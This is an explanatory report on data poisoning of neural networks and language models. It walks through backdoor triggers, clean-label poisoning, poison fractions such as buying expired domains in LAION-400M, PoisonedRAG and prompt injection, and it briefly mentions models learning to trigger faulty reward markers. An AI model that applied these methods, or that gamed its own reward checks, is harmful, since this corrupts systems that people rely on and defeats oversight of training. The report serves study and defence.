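# Data poisoning and learned representations: why deep neural networks do not reject contradictory training data, and what defends them

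## Training, learned representations and data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Almost any system that learns from data is vulnerable. Deep neural networks need separate discussion because they learn their internal features from the training data, and standard training has no step that rejects an example for conflicting with the others. An attacker who controls a small part of the data can therefore change what a network learns.

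Developers often train models on data from strangers, such as scraped web pages, public datasets and conversations with users. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, lists some real cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, built to learn language from the people who talked to it, picked up offensive statements. A group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to poison Google's image search.

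### How a network learns from examples

A training example for a classifier is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, the answer the model should give. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early deep network for images. The network's training set is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One training example is a photograph of a frog with the label "frog".

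The photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below, using adjustable weights, and passes the results (its activations) to the layer above. The activations of the last hidden layer, just below the layer that produces the answer, are the learned representation of the input. In this classifier they form a vector of 193 numbers, so every photograph becomes a point in a 193-dimensional space. The components of that vector, or directions in the space, are the network's features, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.

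The final layer does comparatively little. It takes the representation h, computes a score w·h + b for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each class has its own weight vector w and constant b. Cinà and colleagues describe a network as a feature extractor followed by a classification layer. Training from scratch adjusts both parts. In the kind of fine-tuning they describe, the developer downloads a trained feature extractor, leaves it unchanged, and trains only the classification layer on new data. Developers also fine-tune whole networks.

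The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the label. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives "frog" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The formula uses whatever label the dataset contains, whether or not it is correct.

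Training lowers the loss in many small gradient steps. For each step the training program takes a batch of examples (128 in this classifier), averages their losses, and computes the gradient g, which gives for every weight the rate at which the average loss would rise if that weight grew. It then moves all the weights, written together as θ, a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Many training programs, including the one Shafahi and colleagues used, also rescale the step for each weight, but the principle is the same. In the final layer, one example contributes (p − t)h to the gradient for a class's weight vector, where p is the probability the network gave that class and t is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. A plain gradient step on a frog photograph thus raises the "frog" score of that photograph and of every other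 input whose representation points in a similar direction. The representation therefore largely determines which other inputs get different answers after the network trains on one example.

A language model learns in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on worked mathematics problems. One has 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and processes text one character at a time, with about 57 distinct characters. At each position, the input is the text so far and the label is the next character. The loss is again −log p, averaged over positions. Training ran for 5,000 gradient steps, each using 32 passages of 256 characters, or roughly 8,000 predictions. The learned representation at each position is a vector of 768 numbers, from which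 the final layer predicts the next character.

### The aims of poisoning

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the adversary directly controls the model's parameters. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for changes to data, while others also use it for attacks that alter the training procedure as well. The difference matters for defence because a victim of data poisoning still controls the training procedure and can change it.

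An attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy. NIST calls this an availability attack, and others call it indiscriminate or untargeted. It is usually the easiest kind to notice, because a large drop in accuracy shows up in routine tests.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email without otherwise damaging the filter, since that would reveal the attack. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can add to the filter's training data by sending emails to people inside an organisation.

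The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture or an unusual phrase in a text. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. The attacker needs some influence over the training data, to teach the model the association, and over later inputs, to present the trigger. In language models, the behaviour can be something other than a wrong class label. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that aim to make the model's output contain an insult, and others in which the trigger is a style of sentence structure.

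Researchers measure targeted and backdoor attacks by the attack success rate, the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker wanted. They usually also report accuracy on clean inputs, because testing is more likely to reveal an attack that noticeably lowers it.

### Clean labels, dirty labels and the amount of poison

A dirty-label poison has a label that a careful person would call wrong. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) give the example of a tweet full of hate speech that the attacker has labelled as containing none, which a reviewer can catch by reading the tweet. A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human inspector. The attacker alters the input instead, perhaps by changing pixel values too slightly for anyone to see.

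Clean-label attacks are realistic wherever attackers can supply inputs but not labels. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared analysis service and antivirus software then labels it. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that process images and text, reports that checks for inconsistent labels work less well against such poison. However, clean-label backdoors generally succeed less often and typically need more poisoned examples.

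The poison count, M, is the number of poisoned examples in an attack. The poison fraction is their share of the whole training set, which *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, writes in effect as M / (N + M) for N clean examples. One attack can have a smaller fraction than another but a larger count. Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images in some attacks on their CIFAR-10 classifier, or roughly 0.1% of a training set of 50,000. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites an earlier finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired internet domains that the dataset still pointed to. That fraction is a tenth as large, but because LAION-400M has some 400 million images, the count is about 40,000, or 800 times as large.

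### Related errors and attacks

Accidental label noise also puts false labels into training data, but nobody chooses where they fall. In the simplest model, every label has the same chance of being flipped. Angluin and Laird (1987) proved in *Learning from Noisy Examples* that, for an important class of logical formulas, an efficient algorithm can find the correct rule at any noise rate below one half. At such rates, the correct label remains the more likely one for every input. An attacker, however, can concentrate false labels on one kind of input so that they outnumber the true ones there, while the error rate over the whole dataset stays tiny.

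An adversarial example is an input that an attacker modifies so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model's parameters. The attacker also modifies a triggered input to a backdoored model, but the trigger works only because the model learned to respond to it from poisoned training data.

Prompt injection, an attack on language models, also does not change the model's parameters. Untrusted text in the input, such as a web page the model is summarising, contains instructions that override those of the developer or user. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Removing the untrusted text from the input removes the injected instructions.

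Many language models also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. This lets operators, and also attackers, change the information behind the answers without retraining the model. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers added five false texts per target question to a collection of 2,681,468 documents and obtained the answer they wanted on 97% of the questions. An operator who finds such texts can remove them from the index, whereas deleting a poisoned training example does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. The same false web page could enter a search index and later a training set.

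### History

Theorists studied data poisoning before practical attacks appeared. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, trace the theory to Leslie Valiant, who in 1985 studied a learner that receives, with some fixed probability, an example chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner's state. Valiant suspected that learning is possible only when such errors are very rare. Theorists still study variants of this problem. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who also chooses the subset. Practical attacks began in computer security. In 2006 Roberto Perdisci and colleagues misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter block legitimate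 mail by adding training messages, marked as spam, that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary surface, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one well-placed example raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, the first backdoor attack on deep networks, and used images of stop signs with stickers to teach a classifier specific mistakes.

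### Three senses of "contradictory"

People who ask why a network does not reject contradictory data may have different things in mind.

The simplest case is a direct contradiction, in which the same input appears with different answers. Krestnikov built training sets in which each of 5,000 mathematics problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. No model can give both answers full probability, so the conflict is visible in the data even without knowing which answer is right.

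A rule contradiction is a conflict between an example and a rule that the other examples follow. In Kearns and Li's formal terms, a rule h agrees with an example (x, b) if h(x) = b, and is consistent with a set of examples if it agrees with all of them. A frog photograph labelled "aeroplane" disagrees with the rule "name the animal or object shown", even if that photograph occurs only once. Whether any contradiction remains depends on which rules the learner can express. The rule "name the object shown, unless there is a yellow square in the corner, in which case answer aeroplane" is consistent with both clean photographs and backdoor poison. Large networks can express a great many exceptions. In one experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, the final layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images. They point out that such a layer is certain to fit all of its training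 data if there are no duplicate images.

False answers can also follow a rule. The wrong solutions in one of Krestnikov's training sets contain random errors, while those in another contain coherent errors, produced by applying the same false rule to every problem of a given type. When true and false solutions are equally common and equally regular, the data alone provide no basis for treating the false ones as exceptions. Deliberate poison tends to be coherent because an attacker wants the model to learn something specific.

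Finally, an example can contradict a trained model by carrying a label to which the model currently gives a low probability. A person may see no mistake in such an example. Shafahi and colleagues made pictures that human inspectors would correctly label "frog" but that a clean network would classify as aeroplanes. Similarly, a model may give a true fact that is missing from its earlier training data as low a probability as a false one. Ordinary training also depends on disagreement with the current model, because when the model already gives a label a probability close to 1, the loss is near zero and the example changes almost nothing.

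## Why standard training accepts contradictory examples

The argument that deep neural networks have no built-in defence against poisoned data has five premises:

1. Standard training lowers the average loss over all examples, and no step tests one example against another.
2. Large networks can fit almost any set of labels.
3. Nothing in the training objective favours true labels over false ones.
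4. Poison need not contradict anything else in the training data.
5. A network learns the features that could help to judge an example from the same data, including any poison.

If the first two premises hold, a false example stays in the training set and the network can learn it along with the true ones. This would matter less if true answers were easier to learn than false ones, or if poison could be detected from contradictions in the data or from the network's features. According to premises 3 to 5, none of these protects reliably. Testing those premises requires experiments with false data, attacks and defences, so the report returns to them when it presents that evidence. The first two premises concern the training procedure and the capacity of networks, and can be tested directly with some arithmetic and a few experiments.

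### How the loss combines conflicting labels

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as passively accepting all their training data, even when it contradicts what they have already learned. The paper compares nine earlier methods for updating a trained network and finds that none had a step for detecting conflicts.

A small example shows what happens instead. Suppose one input appears 100 times in the training data, 90 times with label A and 10 times with label B. The network gives the same output every time, so it has to settle on a single probability p for A, which leaves 1 − p for B. The average loss on these records is

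−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest when 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9 and a loss of about 0.33. If the network all but ignored the B records and set p to 0.99, each B record would have a loss of 4.6 and the average would rise to 0.47. The network with the lowest loss is therefore the one that reproduces the proportions of the labels, including the mistaken ones.

The gradient shows how much each record contributes. The network computes a score s, called a logit, and converts it into the probability of label A, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Each record pushes s toward its own label with a force of 1 minus the probability of that label. At p = 0.9, an A record pushes with force 0.1 and a B record with force 0.9, so each B record pushes nine times as hard. The 90 A records and 10 B records balance because 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. Cross-entropy therefore gives each B record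 more weight than an A record, whereas a procedure designed to reject contradictions would give it less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive the same factor for logistic regression, which works like a final layer without a network beneath it, and conclude that outliers can dominate a model's parameters.

Still, the most probable answer is A. To change that, an attacker who cannot remove the 90 A records would need 91 B records for the same input, rather than 10, to outnumber them. This is real protection, but a language model that samples its answers from its probabilities would answer B one time in ten.

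However, the attacker needs a majority of the labels only on the inputs under attack. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives an example with strings of 0s and 1s, where the correct label depends only on how many 1s a string contains. The learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, so it takes a majority vote among strings with the same number of 1s. The attacker selects a few of these groups, which together cover at least 10% of all strings, and flips just over half of the labels in each. The learner then mislabels at least 10% of all strings, although the attacker flipped only slightly more than 5% of the labels in the dataset.

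### The effect of one bad example

Statisticians measure how well an estimator, such as the mean or median, withstands bad data by its breakdown point, the largest share of corrupted data it can take before its result can become arbitrarily wrong. If nine of ten numbers are 10 and the tenth is 1,000, their mean is 109 and their median is 10. If the tenth is a million instead, the mean rises to 100,009 and the median stays at 10. One bad value can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is zero. The median of ten numbers is midway between the fifth and sixth smallest, so it withstands four bad values but not five. In large datasets its breakdown point approaches one half.

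Training averages losses and gradients, so it shares some of the mean's sensitivity to extreme values. A number in a mean can be any size, while the gradient of one example's loss with respect to a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. But the gradient for the final layer's weights also grows with the length of the representation vector, and the example contributes again on every pass through the data until the network fits it. Some loss functions and voting schemes cap an example's influence, but standard training does not use them.

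Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate how far one example moves the trained weights. Koh and Liang adapted them to machine learning. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise R, so the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Now add a bad example z with a small weight δ. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where

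∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + δ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, or simply HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The second term already contains the small factor δ, so replacing θ̂ + Δ with θ̂ there makes little difference. This leaves HΔ + δ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −δH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Adding one ordinary record to a large dataset corresponds to δ = 1/n. The gradient ∇L is large when the trained model gives the record's label a low probability. The factor H⁻¹ keeps the shift in the weights small in directions that would raise the loss on many other examples, but one record can move the weights a long way in directions that hardly affect those examples. None of these terms depends on whether the label is true.

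The 90/10 example is a quick check of the formula. The logit is the only parameter, and the second derivative of the average loss is p(1 − p) = 0.09. The loss on one more B record has a gradient of 0.9, so the formula gives a change in the logit of −(1/100) × 0.9/0.09 = −0.1. The actual change is −0.095, from log(90/10) to log(90/11). Adding an A record instead would raise the logit by only 0.011.

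The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached the minimum. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang tested the formula, with a correction to H, on a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. The predicted effects of removing a training example had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual effects, which is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) add that the estimate can be inaccurate for groups of examples, because removing a group may move the weights too far for the approximation to hold. Most attackers use more than one poisoned example, so the formula is better at explaining why poisoning works than at predicting how well an attack will work.

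Koh and Liang also show that a few records can strongly influence a model's predictions where data are sparse. They trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Every label was correct, but the model made these errors because the thousands of adult records did little to outweigh those of the four children.

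### Fitting arbitrary labels

The compromise at p = 0.9 arises because the conflicting records have identical inputs. If two photographs differ by even a few pixels, a large enough network can give each its own label. Both losses then fall towards zero, so the conflict no longer shows up in the loss.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how far this goes. They took standard image networks and trained them twice, once on the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random one. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With random labels there is nothing to learn about new images, so a network can succeed only by fitting each training image separately. These are the accuracies without regularisers, which are additions to training meant to discourage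 overfitting:

| Network and dataset | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

The networks trained on random labels fitted almost all of those labels but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers kept the learning rate and other settings the same, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

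Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels when trained with two common regularisers, dropout and weight decay. The exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels with weight decay turned on. In practice, then, networks can fit "almost any" labels, though this depends somewhat on the training set-up.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that each lands at a different point. It then gives each hidden unit a threshold so that the first input activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can then be set one at a time. The first unit's weight makes the output for the first input match its label, the second unit's weight does the same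 for the second input without changing the output for the first, and so on. The construction works equally well for true and false labels. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the experiment implies that deep networks are not limited to simple rules, even in effect, yet they generalise well on natural data. Premise 2 is therefore well supported, but it means only that a typical network's size does not force it to leave out a false label. The network could still store that label as an isolated exception that barely affects other inputs, and networks do tolerate a good deal of random error. So an attacker needs the network both to fit the false label and to extend the false answer to the inputs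 the attacker cares about.

### A limit on every learner

A developer might hope to fix all this by adding a step that checks for contradictions. There are situations in which no such step could work. Kearns and Li proved a limit for Valiant's setting of malicious error, in which an adversary chooses each training example, both input and label, with probability η. If a learner must guarantee an error rate below ε on clean data, it cannot tolerate a malicious error rate of

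η = ε/(1 + ε)

or higher. For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 1/11, or about 9%.

Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Suppose there are only two inputs, a common one that makes up 90% of clean data and a rare one that makes up 10%. Two rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one, and either could be the true rule. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it submits the rare input with the wrong label. Out of 1,100 examples, on average, 900 are clean examples of the common input, 100 are clean examples of the rare input, and 100 come from the adversary. The learner therefore receives the rare input 200 times, half with each label, and would receive the same mixture if the other rule were true. It cannot tell from the data which half is false, and more data of the same kind will not help. If it chooses the wrong rule, it will be wrong on 10% of clean data.

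The limit holds for any learner, however much computing power or data it has. In return, it assumes a lot about the adversary and the task:

- Besides the learner's state, the adversary knows the true rule and the distribution of the data.
- The learner has to succeed on every possible distribution of inputs, including one built to defeat it.
- The adversary can insert inputs of its choice. If it can change only the labels of examples picked by chance, Diochnos shows that learning is possible at any rate below one half, as with random noise.

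Many real attackers know less than this adversary, and real data are rarely so unfavourable. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc and colleagues (2026) point out that the worst case depends on a single input that occurs many times. In the example, a learner that may answer at random can halve its error to 5% by tossing a coin on the rare input. They proved that such halving is possible in general with a reasonable amount of data, and that learners giving fixed answers can match it when no single input is common. But some attackers have the added advantage of choosing which clean examples to replace. The best guaranteed error rate for fixed answers then rises to about 2η, or 18% when one example in eleven is corrupt. Blanc and colleagues also note that the noise rate essentially sets a lower limit on the error in such adversarial models.

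For learners that give fixed answers, choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data gives the best possible guarantee against malicious error. So, in the worst case, adding a test for contradictions could not improve on counting errors. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute for the error count that gives confident mistakes extra weight. Such substitutes can provably reduce the robustness of linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) cites a result that any method minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) substitute tolerates a malicious error rate of at most about εγ, where γ is the margin, the gap between the examples and the boundary. The algorithm in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* avoids convex losses and tolerates more, by a factor that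 grows slowly as the margin shrinks. For small margins, both tolerated rates are far below the general limit.

The tolerable rate of false examples is also lower when the learner has no other examples that could expose them. Kearns and Li considered a learner that sees only cases meant to satisfy a rule, where the rule requires some combination of n yes-or-no properties. The tolerable rate is then below ε/(n − 1). With 101 properties and a target of 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1), this bound is 0.1%.

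Guarantees against poisoning are possible if the adversary can distort each training answer only slightly. Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, studied small networks that predict a number, and let the adversary shift every training answer by up to a fixed amount. Under some assumptions about the data, their algorithm, which does not use ordinary gradients, recovers weights close to the true ones, with an error that depends on the size of the permitted shift. Class labels can't be distorted slightly in this way, because any change to a label makes it a different class.

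### Why training does not drop surprising examples

A rule that skips examples with unusually high loss can work only after the network has learned something, possibly from the poison. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, so every example starts with a loss of about 2.3 and none stands out.

A more basic problem with rejecting surprising examples is that rare but correct ones are surprising too. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the observation that image and text data have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. Even a large dataset therefore contains some kinds only once. A dataset might contain one photograph of a kiwi and one of a drone, both labelled "bird". Neither looks like the other images labelled "bird", so a partly trained network may give both labels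 a low probability. Dropping both examples would remove the mislabelled drone, but also the network's only information about kiwis.

Feldman calls a label memorised if the model gives it after training on the full dataset but is unlikely to give it after training without that one example. Whether memorising helps depends on how common the kind is. If it makes up around 1/n of all data, where n is the number of training examples, new cases will probably turn up and the memorised label will help with them. If the kind is far rarer, the label is useless. From a single example the learner cannot tell which case it is in. Feldman proved, for a simplified model with correct labels, that

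error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples not fitted)

Here τ is the expected share of future data belonging to a kind that appeared exactly once in training. Feldman calculated how much error a learner adds by not fitting the examples that are the only one of their kind. He used 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

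Experiments support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated which training labels image networks had memorised. Some of the memorised examples were outliers or mislabelled, but others were unusual, correctly labelled images that considerably improved accuracy on similar test images. Removing the memorised examples from training lowered accuracy. Feldman also cites networks trained with differential privacy, which strictly limits what a model can learn from any one example. On photographs of house numbers, one such network was 82.7% accurate, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without differential privacy.

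One set of experiments seems to suggest that networks don't need to memorise, because several regularisers made them worse at fitting random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that with nearly all of these regularisers the networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, so they were still memorising useful examples. With the two that left a small part of the true labels unfitted, accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical data, and warns that memorising errors may hurt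 a model when there are many of them.

Mislabelled examples and useful rare examples are both surprising, and they are hard to tell apart by their effect on the model. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, they look the same when measured by self-influence, the effect that training on an example has on the model's answer to that same example. They differ in whether they help with other inputs, and a developer can find that out only with trustworthy test cases of the same rare kind.

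Feldman's argument does not justify fitting every label. If a mislabelled picture belongs to a common kind, the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples, so memorising the false one is unnecessary and may do harm. A filter could reasonably drop surprising labels from common kinds. Memorising a one-off example is justified only if its label is more likely to be right than any alternative. That is usually true of honest data with few errors, but an attacker can make it false for a chosen kind of input by supplying the only examples of that kind.

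## What resistance networks show to false or conflicting data

Networks often give correct answers even when many of their training labels are false. This seems to contradict premise 3, that nothing in the training objective favours true labels over false ones. But most of the evidence concerns random errors, and networks are usually much less resistant to coherent errors.

### Random errors

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and colleagues reported that networks can learn from data with a great many random labels. Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose someone replaces 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones. The 20% left unchanged are right, and so are a tenth of the random ones, so 28% of the frog photographs are still labelled "frog". Each of the other nine labels appears on 8% of them. A network that reproduces these proportions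 on new frog photographs gives "frog" the highest probability, although 72% of the frog labels it was trained on are wrong. If all the wrong labels were "aeroplane", it would give "aeroplane" the highest probability. In both cases the network picks the most common label, which doesn't require it to distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

Networks also tend to learn regular patterns before they fit exceptions, as Devansh Arpit and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to reason, this also happens in language model pretraining. One possible reason is that gradient steps from examples that follow one pattern push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while the effects of random false labels partly cancel out. The network fits those labels later, largely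 one by one.

Researchers have used this order of learning against label noise. As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) recounts, Han and colleagues (2018) filtered out examples whose loss was still high early in training. Liu and colleagues (2020) gave a reason for early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises the false labels. Both methods rely on false labels being exceptions. Coherent poison forms its own regular pattern, so a network may learn it as early as it learns the truth.

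More recent tests show that language models tolerate random errors only up to a point. For *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tuned three models to classify reviews as positive or negative, after flipping some of the training labels. The models reached these accuracies:

| Model (parameters) | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
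| GPT-2 (124 million) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2 did only slightly better than guessing, even though most labels were still correct and a learner that took a majority vote among many similar reviews would have lost little accuracy. In a translation task, the researchers replaced 40% of the correct translations with unrelated sentences, and Llama-2 lost less than two points from a quality score of 52, perhaps because the wrong translations had nothing in common with one another. The results are somewhat erratic, since Llama-2 did much worse on a question-answering task with 30% false answers than with 40%.

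Tolerance usually falls when the errors have some structure. The same paper cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an older language model, withstands artificial label noise but does considerably worse with realistic errors, which depend on the input. *Shape of Thought* cites Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that language models tolerated many isolated mistakes in worked solutions, such as a single miscalculation, but that even a few logical errors that spoiled all the later steps did a lot of harm. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), which mostly concerns random errors, also reports that classifiers are more fragile when label corruption is systematic.

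The same contrast appears in reinforcement learning, where a program or another model marks a language model's answers and training reinforces the answers that earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty marking. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Another model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance varies. Marking errors are far more harmful when the model can learn to trigger them, for instance by using a phrase that the marker wrongly rewards. Such errors can stop the model from improving or ruin it, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

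*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an exception in reward models, which learn from people's ratings to score a language model's answers. A systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected them. Random ratings did more damage, lowering accuracy on one benchmark to 75.7% when they made up half of the data. This is probably because a coherent error does harm only if it changes something the model has to get right. A consistent shift mostly preserves which of two answers has the higher rating, and a reward model needs little else.

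### Equal numbers of true and false answers

In most experiments with random errors, the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so these experiments cannot show whether training itself favours the truth. Krestnikov removed that advantage by using training sets with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. The wrong solutions either contain random errors, such as 2x + 11 where the answer is 2x + 15, or follow a coherent false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained transformers, the standard kind of language model, from scratch at four sizes, with four runs for each.

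With random errors, the largest of the four models gave the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one for 87.4% of problems. This measure, called pair accuracy, exaggerates the preference for correct answers. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, the average for the random errors, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution is then more probable than any wrong one, although correct and wrong solutions have the same total probability.

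Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error generator could produce for each problem, and added up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

Since each problem occurs once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that reproduces the frequencies in the data scores exactly 50%. It makes no difference how the model divides the other half among the wrong solutions. These are the averages over the four runs:

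| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: summed share | Coherent errors: summed share | Coherent errors: solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, training favoured correct answers over random errors. The share of correct answers was 59.0%, and Krestnikov got 59.4% with problems from a different generator. This preference is modest, at 9 points above 50%, while pair accuracy is 37 points above 50%.

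The smaller models showed no preference for correct answers, but their low scores do not mean that they preferred errors. Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never occur in the data, which could hide a small preference for correct answers. On a related set of problems with no false solutions, the smallest model scored only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. With the other generator's problems, the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

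Correct answers had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any size. The false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem, so there is nothing to add up and the two measures cannot diverge in the same way. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts generally have a higher probability. The shares are close to 50% for solutions of equal length.

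Premise 3 is therefore slightly too strong. Training can give correct answers a small advantage over errors that the model cannot predict, but it gave them none over these coherent errors. When Krestnikov paired each correct solution with four random errors, the largest model scored 36.1%, whereas a model that matched frequencies would have scored 20%. With coherent errors, the model favored the more common rule. It ranked the false solution higher in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

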